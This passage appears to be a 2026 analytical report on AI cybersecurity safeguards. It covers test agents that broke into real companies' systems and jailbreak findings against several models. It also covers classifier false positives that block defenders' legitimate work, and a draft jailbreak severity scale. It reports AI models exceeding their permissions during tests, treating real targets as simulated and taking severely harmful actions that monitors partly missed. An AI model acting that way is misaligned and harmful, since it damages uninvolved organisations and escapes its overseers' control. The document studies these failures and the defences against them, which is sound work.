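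The design of the test made the incident worse, because agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to get the answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident were among these 198.

The other cases happened because Irregular, which was testing models for Anthropic, Meta and Google, had left internet access on by mistake. A separate OpenAI model attacked a real website in the same way. In some exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

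| Developer | When the break-in happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 10–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic (fourth case) | January | August | After August 31 |
| Meta | – | Late July | August 5 |
| Google (three companies) | May | Late July | September 18 |

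The late-July dates for Meta and Google are based on a statement by Irregular that it had notified the relevant developers then, reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed its three cases about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start a review on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious code ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

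Anthropic took about a day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. But its search of 141,006 test runs missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August as staff assembled records for METR to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because its instructions had told the models they had no internet access. After closer study, Anthropic withdrew that view and concluded that the models had been too ready to read evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation, and too willing to do harm to finish the task. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models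 did so about 30 percent of the time.

That reversal is a reason to be cautious about Google's account. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's position that its model did no harm, was not misaligned, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Outsiders would need the test records to check these claims. Meta disclosed even less at first. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems. In August, ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had neither confirmed this nor released a full report.

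### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning in every training run and test where the model can use tools and is at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

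Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets rules for outside testers, who must verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that every task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and monitor the run live. Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process.

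These are sensible measures, and most of them were available before the break-ins. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later found that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. In the first half of 2026, these companies could not run such tests safely, mainly because they had not treated the tests themselves as dangerous.

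Better monitoring won't solve the whole problem. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old records, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation led them to classify the environment as one. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, though.

Sealing the environment off from the internet also makes some abilities hard to measure. In one of its own tests, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

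Because four developers shared a tester, one company's mistake affected all of them. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side could assume the other had closed the connection. The Record reports that Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, so the table above may be incomplete.

The break-ins also exposed a gap in the thresholds. Most of them govern release, but OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Critical level does cover development, and in August the company said that its upcoming Astra models might reach that level. On September 28 it halted the rollout of one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

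### Running out of hard tasks

Even a perfectly contained test is of little use if it is too easy. In November 2026 METR reported that the abilities it tracks, mostly in software and AI research, were becoming harder to measure, and that the length of task models can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new and harder tasks, public models could manage work that takes skilled humans up to 27 hours, and they usually matched or beat the people who attempted its coding and optimisation tasks.

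Hacking tests have the same problem, since the newest models already solve nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and replacing those tasks is slow. Just timing three experts on each of 50 new 27-hour tasks would take 4,050 hours, or about ten weeks for ten experts working full time. By then, at METR's rate, the models' time horizon would have grown by more than half.

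## Blocking harmful requests while letting defenders work

Once a developer knows that its model can hack, it has to keep attackers from using that ability while keeping the model available to everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this in layers. They train their models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on users' requests and the models' answers, and later search stored records for abuse that the first two layers missed.

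### What happens to a request

Refusal training adds less overhead than any other layer. The developer rewards the model during training for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, so a refusal comes out of the same computation as any other answer and adds no delay. However, users can try to persuade the model to comply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An intruder could make such a claim by writing that a network's owner has hired him to test it.

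OpenAI has recently put more effort into refusals. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure describes ordinary use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that other AI models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, and they leave out the classifiers that protect the public version. Still, if about one disguised request in twelve works, a patient attacker will soon get through, so refusals can't be the only layer.

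Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 without classifiers, using harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas. With no standing instructions, the model gave some harmful help on 5.3 percent of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation, harmful help fell to 0.5 percent and needless refusals rose to 0.3 percent. Hacking is only part of that test, but the low refusal rate suggests that the classifiers cause most of the interruptions users complain about.

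Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Because the classifiers check answers as well as requests, they can catch an innocent-looking question that gets a dangerous answer. Anthropic trained them on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, where it expects the most widespread abuse.

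Using two stages saves computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the second classifier uses a tenth as much computing power as the main model and that the probe sends it 5 percent of traffic. Checking all traffic with the second classifier would add 10 percent to the computing power used, while checking only what the probe sends adds 0.5 percent. Most users would also avoid the wait for a second check. However, the second classifier never checks attacks that the probe misses, so Anthropic has to set the probe to send on a good deal of harmless traffic.

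On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that the classifiers block from Fable 5.1. Anthropic introduced this fallback with Fable 5 in June and tells users when it happens. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers them therefore loses the newer model's extra skill but still has a capable model, though one with its own safeguards.

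OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that don't seem related to security. Some of these checks look for a model acting without authorisation rather than for a malicious user, but they interrupt the user's work all the same. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for programmers who connect to Astra directly, the task ends. OpenAI runs this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools outside the company, and acknowledges that it takes significant computing power.

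### Four categories of security work

In July Anthropic published a list that sorts security work by how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. The examples here are a small selection.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; moving from machine to machine inside a network | Block until Anthropic can limit it to trusted users |
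| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Repairing a flaw somebody has already identified; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Defenders do some of the prohibited work too. For example, security testers regularly check whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic still blocks help with this because the technique is common in real attacks and could cause serious harm. The list doesn't include fraud without a hacking element or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers cover some of these activities.

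Anthropic blocks much of the work in the low-risk row as a safety margin, even though it does not consider that work highly concerning. In simplified terms, a classifier gives each exchange a danger score and blocks everything above a cut-off. The margin is needed because classifiers are imperfect. They give some attacks low scores, so the developer lowers the cut-off to catch them and also blocks harmless requests with similar scores.

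A margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful. If a jailbreak lowers requests' scores only slightly, those that get past the classifier are mostly ones Anthropic already thought harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin for this model much larger than in any previous launch. Anthropic then added another classifier in response to a reported jailbreak, and accepted that this would flag more routine coding and debugging.

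OpenAI allows and blocks roughly the same kinds of requests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a public version that does defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, while OpenAI blocks exploit creation. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company has assessed as higher risk. This lets OpenAI use information that the text of a request doesn't contain. But it could also lead Astra to refuse legitimate requests from security researchers, whose activity may look much like an attacker's.

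### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Deciding what to block is hardest when users are searching for vulnerabilities. Under the July rules, Anthropic aimed to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. If several public models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it does little to stop attackers and prevents some defenders from fixing it. If only Fable 5 could find the flaw, it would give attackers help they could not get from other models.

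This is sensible in principle but awkward to apply. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it, and the classifier has to act before then. The rule also depends on what competitors have released, so the right decision can change overnight even if Fable doesn't.

In September Anthropic replaced it with a rule that is easier to check. Any user may have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, but attackers often have only the binary.

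Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off support the decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. In one test on 228 open-source projects, each model had to find a flaw in up-to-date code and turn it into the beginnings of an attack. The model behind Fable 5.1 found something in 78.7 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 percent. Anyone could already use Opus 5 to search source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do it probably gave attackers little that they lacked.

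Anthropic kept its block on writing exploits, the ability that had grown most. In another test, the models had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, into working exploits. Fable 5.1's underlying model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131.

The new line also has a gap, because an attacker could use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and then a less restricted model to write the exploit. Much of the world's software is open source, so attackers can read that code as easily as defenders can.

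### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 4 percent of the other 999,900, or about 40,000. About one in every 422 flagged sessions would then be malicious.

The developer can move the cut-off, but an improvement in one kind of error worsens the other:

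| Safety margin | Attackers caught, of 100 | Harmless sessions flagged | Flags per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 10,000 (1%) | 126 |
| Medium | 95 | 40,000 (4%) | 422 |
| Wide | 99 | 80,000 (8%) | 809 |

Going from the narrow margin to the medium one catches 15 more attackers and interrupts 30,000 more harmless sessions, or 2,000 for each extra attacker. Going from medium to wide interrupts 10,000 for each extra attacker. That could still be worthwhile. The hacker who used Cairn broke into more than 100 sites, so stopping one such person at that rate would mean interrupting about 100 harmless sessions for each break-in prevented. But if the hacker switched to another model and carried on, the interruptions would not have prevented any break-ins.

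So many false positives also limit what a developer can do with a flag. Reviewing 40,000 flags at five minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Banning every flagged account would remove hundreds of honest customers for each attacker. Sending the request to a weaker model is a mild response that suits such weak evidence. To make even one flag in ten a real attacker while still catching 95 attackers, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 4 percent to under 0.09 percent.

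A defender whose agent works through a large program all day will run into the safeguards far more often than someone who asks a single question. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a session of 100 requests has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one interruption.

### What the companies have measured

At the June launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5 percent of sessions triggered a fallback. This often-quoted figure combines the classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and it includes correctly blocked requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate for security work.

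An average also doesn't show that some users are blocked far more often than others. At launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have met the fallback far more often than average. A penetration tester could likewise trigger the cyber classifier in nearly every session while most other customers never notice it. Measured rates can also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of how often the classifier blocked harmless academic questions, warns that its results apply only to the time of testing, because the classifier can change while the model stays the same.

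By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. The announcement also describes this as 60 percent fewer false positives, which is a slightly different claim. Part of the drop came from allowing users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which had previously been blocked. That change reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

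Separate evidence suggests that accuracy also improved. Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of the defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had, though more than Opus 5's. The weakness of this test is that the language model may make some of the same errors as the classifier about what counts as defensive.

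On a test for missed harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's set of known harmful examples. That is reassuring about coverage, but the test can't measure any further improvement, and real attackers disguise their requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company similarly narrowed the margin for biology. Within twelve weeks of the June launch, the classifiers were firing 85 percent less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. A developer can therefore correct an overcautious safeguard within months, but the next model also arrives within months. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin because it is better at hacking, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

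### The complaint from defenders

Security professionals objected as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that it rejected a request to "write secure code". A list Anthropic published a few weeks later classifies secure coding as benign.

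These complaints come from the first days and don't show how common such blocks were. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged in June that many users found the safeguards too broad. Joseph Perla, a company founder, said the blocks were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

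Some critics thought the safeguards would also hold models back in work unrelated to security. In *Fable is Back*, a newsletter essay from July, Alberto suspected that wide safety margins would permanently keep public models at about the level of Opus 4.8. Anthropic intends that limit for hacking, but the September results suggest that it doesn't apply to other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. The safeguards probably account for most of that five-point gap, but Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3 percent.

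A more serious objection is that attackers can use other models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* raised it against the American government's temporary suspension of the two models in June, noting that Chinese companies had released capable open-weight models the same week. The objection applies equally to classifiers, since the attackers behind the Cairn and ARTEX campaigns did not need Fable.

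Anthropic says it had to choose between releasing Fable with overcautious safeguards and not releasing it generally. It told Axios in June that it was starting on the conservative side and would loosen the safeguards over time. OpenAI likewise expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to widen access for defenders. The blogger thezvi defended Anthropic's choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that a user who is sent back to Opus in 5 percent of cases is better off than one who has only Opus.

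That argument works well for ordinary programmers but less well for defenders in an emergency, because the older model also has classifiers, as Hugging Face found in July.

Strict blocking makes the most sense while the protected model is well ahead of anything an attacker can get elsewhere. The gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 at writing exploits suggests such a lead can be large, but Kimi K3's results in July suggest it may last only a few months. During those months, defenders without special access lose the use of the best model. How much this hinders them depends on how quickly a developer can verify who they are and give them a less restricted version.

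## Finding and repairing failed safeguards

Refusals and classifiers sometimes fail. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the model ignore them. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931, which show that a theory built from a finite set of statements is either incomplete or contradictory. It does not help attackers find the prompt. Vassilev therefore recommends that developers keep finding and closing holes until finding a new one costs more than attackers can afford.

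### The repair cycle

Red-teamers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses before criminals do, and outsiders also report jailbreaks. The developer's staff reproduce each jailbreak, rate how serious it is, change the safeguards and test them again. The rating matters because most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock only one or a few tasks. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for every stage of a break-in.

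Red-teamers' findings depend partly on what the developer gives them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers unreleased classifiers, models with all, some or none of their safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, some of them after release. Anthropic patched individual vulnerabilities, but after one of these jailbreaks it redesigned its safeguards because a patch would have left the same kind of weakness in place. Criminals lack this access, so such tests find vulnerabilities sooner than most attackers would.

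To test a repair, staff rerun old jailbreaks to make sure that none works again, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-6 Astra. They also need to try new attacks, since a repair may block the reported prompt but not a close variant. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over many attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. This standard is hard to meet because even a model that resists 99 percent of independent attempts has only a 37 percent chance of resisting 100 in a row.

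Deployers need to retest too, because a change to a product's instructions or tools can create a vulnerability that the developer never saw. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that every such change should automatically trigger a set of prepared test attacks.

### What testers found in 2026

The results below come from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS; The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*; Anthropic's system cards; and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a nonprofit's announcement of its independent comparison.

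| Date (2026) | Safeguards tested | Attackers and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's classifiers | Red-teamers; over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| April | GPT-5.5 | AISI; six hours | Universal jailbreak |
| June | Fable 5 | AISI; a few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, later for some multi-step tasks |
| June | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Public contest; about 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
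| July | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI; 1,500 attacks on each | No universal jailbreak |
| July | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI; 1,500 attacks on each | 249 and 448 universal jailbreaks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs; about 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The number of attempts is a poor measure of how strong a safeguard is. Contestants made about 100,000 attempts and found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, whereas AISI's specialists got partway through Fable 5's defences in hours. Contestants also faced limits that real attackers don't. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

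CNAS attributes some of the change after January to an automated attack method that AISI published in February. However, Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about five days applying the method to a model with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and made some progress but found no universal jailbreak.

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the jailbreak. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times and may well have fixed the vulnerability, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

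FAR.AI's comparison gives some reassurance about OpenAI's next model. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as hacking or biological weapons. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI spent the equivalent of more than $14,200 without finding any. It calls resistance to these techniques a minimum standard, because a skilled team would also invent new attacks. Still, other developers had already learned to stop these techniques, so the limits of the science don't explain most of the failures in Grok and Gemini.

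There is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaks harder to find. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73 percent of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. But AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

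By September, progress at Anthropic was less clear. The company found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5 to a revised version of that attacker, although the underlying model had become better at hacking. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. Four sessions produced one, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Another contractor, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

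AISI did not test the new model before its release, so the September results do not include findings from the testers who had made the most progress against Fable 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards". This claim is in some tension with AISI's own statement in the system card that Anthropic had published at the launch.

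Within a few hours, AISI had developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but was working on changes that might make this possible.

Anthropic's claim is defensible under its own definition of "universal", which the system card reserves for jailbreaks that unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. AISI didn't describe its jailbreak that way. But anyone who read only the June 12 statement would not have learned that a government team had a jailbreak covering more than one area and was still improving it. FAR.AI's three-quarters rule would have made the claim easier to check, though AISI has not published the share of requests on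 which its jailbreak worked.

Anthropic had also written that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's first success came much sooner, although it covered only single questions. AISI warned that its interim results, from a short test with newly adapted methods, did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

On June 30 Anthropic said that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, meaning that they got the model to answer ambiguous or probably harmless requests but did not produce the core harmful behaviour. This later statement is harder to reconcile with AISI's findings, because AISI had described some of the steps it obtained as malicious. Anthropic did not explain how that result counted as minor. AISI's blog listed no follow-up by late October, so the public doesn't know whether the improved attack worked.

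In September Anthropic said instead that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Its example was a universal jailbreak that is easy to find and easy to use on a model that greatly helps attackers. This is a weaker assurance than the one in June, because a universal jailbreak that only a few specialists could find might not count as critical.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

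On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected defenders, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A hacker soon publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic denied this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A report by Amazon researchers had far greater consequences. They got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report reached the American government, which had issued an executive order on advanced AI a week before the launch.

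Accounts differ on what happened next. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that the order did not specify the security concern.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

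Anthropic, Amazon and the government then reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after being unavailable for nearly three weeks. The model had been available for three days before that.

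The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Very rarely, the model may still give some information, which Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. The change also increased false positives. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the repair may have done more to restore the government's confidence than to stop attackers. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the order, decided to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

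### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5 in this way. Techzine also judged the flaw minor at most and the government's response disproportionate, but admitted that it knew little about the details.

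The administration, by contrast, said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a better argument for concern. Anthropic had itself decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public had access to something close to Mythos 5.

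That argument depends on what else the technique could do. Anthropic's comparison covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and is weaker evidence of whether the same technique would have found harder ones that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but officials could hardly have confirmed this by the evening of June 12. A short suspension while they checked would have been easier to justify than one of nearly three weeks.

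The public evidence on the finding itself favours Anthropic. The looser rule on searching source code also supports Anthropic's position, because less than three months after the order, the company was openly offering much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute lasted so long partly because there was no agreed way to settle it. In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

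An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they can raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair exists. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

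In Anthropic's worked example, a hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had used the jailbreak that month, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker zero capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and anyone can find it online.

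The same rule would probably give Amazon's report a rating of CJS-0, because Anthropic found that other models could do everything in it. Anthropic drafted the scale, and this rating would support its side of the argument. The rule is reasonable, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new shouldn't take staff away from one that does. But it makes the rating depend on a comparison with other models, and in June Anthropic, whose product was at stake, ran the comparison that the public saw.

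CNAS had proposed its own criteria on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. In November the Frontier Model Forum published another draft, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. The three overlap a good deal:

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
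| Range of tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Whether it works in long agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

CNAS's depth axis adds a useful distinction between a jailbreak that works for one question and one that works in a longer conversation or throughout an agent's task. AISI's first result on Fable 5 would score low on depth and its second would score higher, a difference that CJS captures only indirectly. Since a real break-in takes many steps, depth is probably a better guide to danger than the number of separate questions a jailbreak works for.

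The proposals also differ over who should do the rating. Anthropic wants companies and governments to share a standard. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to run a permanent process. The agencies would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on several companies' models, rate it and decide what to make public. The response would depend on the rating and could range from a simple patch to cutting off public access. This process would have given officials an independent comparison in June if the agencies had enough staff to run it quickly.

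The Forum's draft scores each axis from zero to three and, like CJS, gives capability gain the most weight. The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The industry still has no finished standard nearly six months after the order against Fable 5.

### Whether the June repair showed capacity

Anthropic had moved staff onto safeguards before the launch. In June, within 18 days of the order, it reviewed the evidence, compared several companies' models, trained a classifier and had the government test it. Some of that time was spent negotiating, and Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so the technical repair may have been much faster. This is good evidence that the company can fix a specific weakness when it has to.

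The conditions were unusually favourable, however. Anthropic had one technique to deal with, Amazon and the government were helping, and nobody could exploit the flaw because the model was switched off. Developers normally have to make repairs while customers, and perhaps attackers, are using the model. The hacker who used Cairn broke into more than 100 websites in about three weeks, so a serious jailbreak that went unrepaired for 18 days could support most of a similar campaign. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

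Blocking one technique 99 percent of the time is also limited protection, because Vassilev's proof implies that other prompts will work. AISI was already modifying a different attack when Fable 5 came out. Developers therefore have to repeat the repair process many times, often for several reports at once.

In June the process for finding and repairing failed safeguards was incomplete. Anthropic already kept Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it was running a contest to find them. But it announced three other basic parts only when Fable 5 was about to return: a public programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks of the model, a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and a commitment to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. None of these ideas was new in security. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had discussed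 adapting the software industry's reporting methods to AI safeguards in September 2025.

The government had no established way to rate a jailbreak, and it turned to export controls, which Anthropic could obey only by cutting off every customer. The episode shows that Anthropic had the skill to make a repair, but neither it nor the government had a reliable way to decide how urgent the repair was.

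Both leading developers have since built more of that process. By September OpenAI had a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks and was helping to develop a common rating system. It is still difficult to tell whether either company fixes jailbreaks as fast as people report them. The robustness chapter of Anthropic's September system card gives detailed test results, but not the number of jailbreak reports received, the number still open or the time each repair took. OpenAI's description of its programme doesn't give those figures either.

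## Giving defenders access and time to repair software

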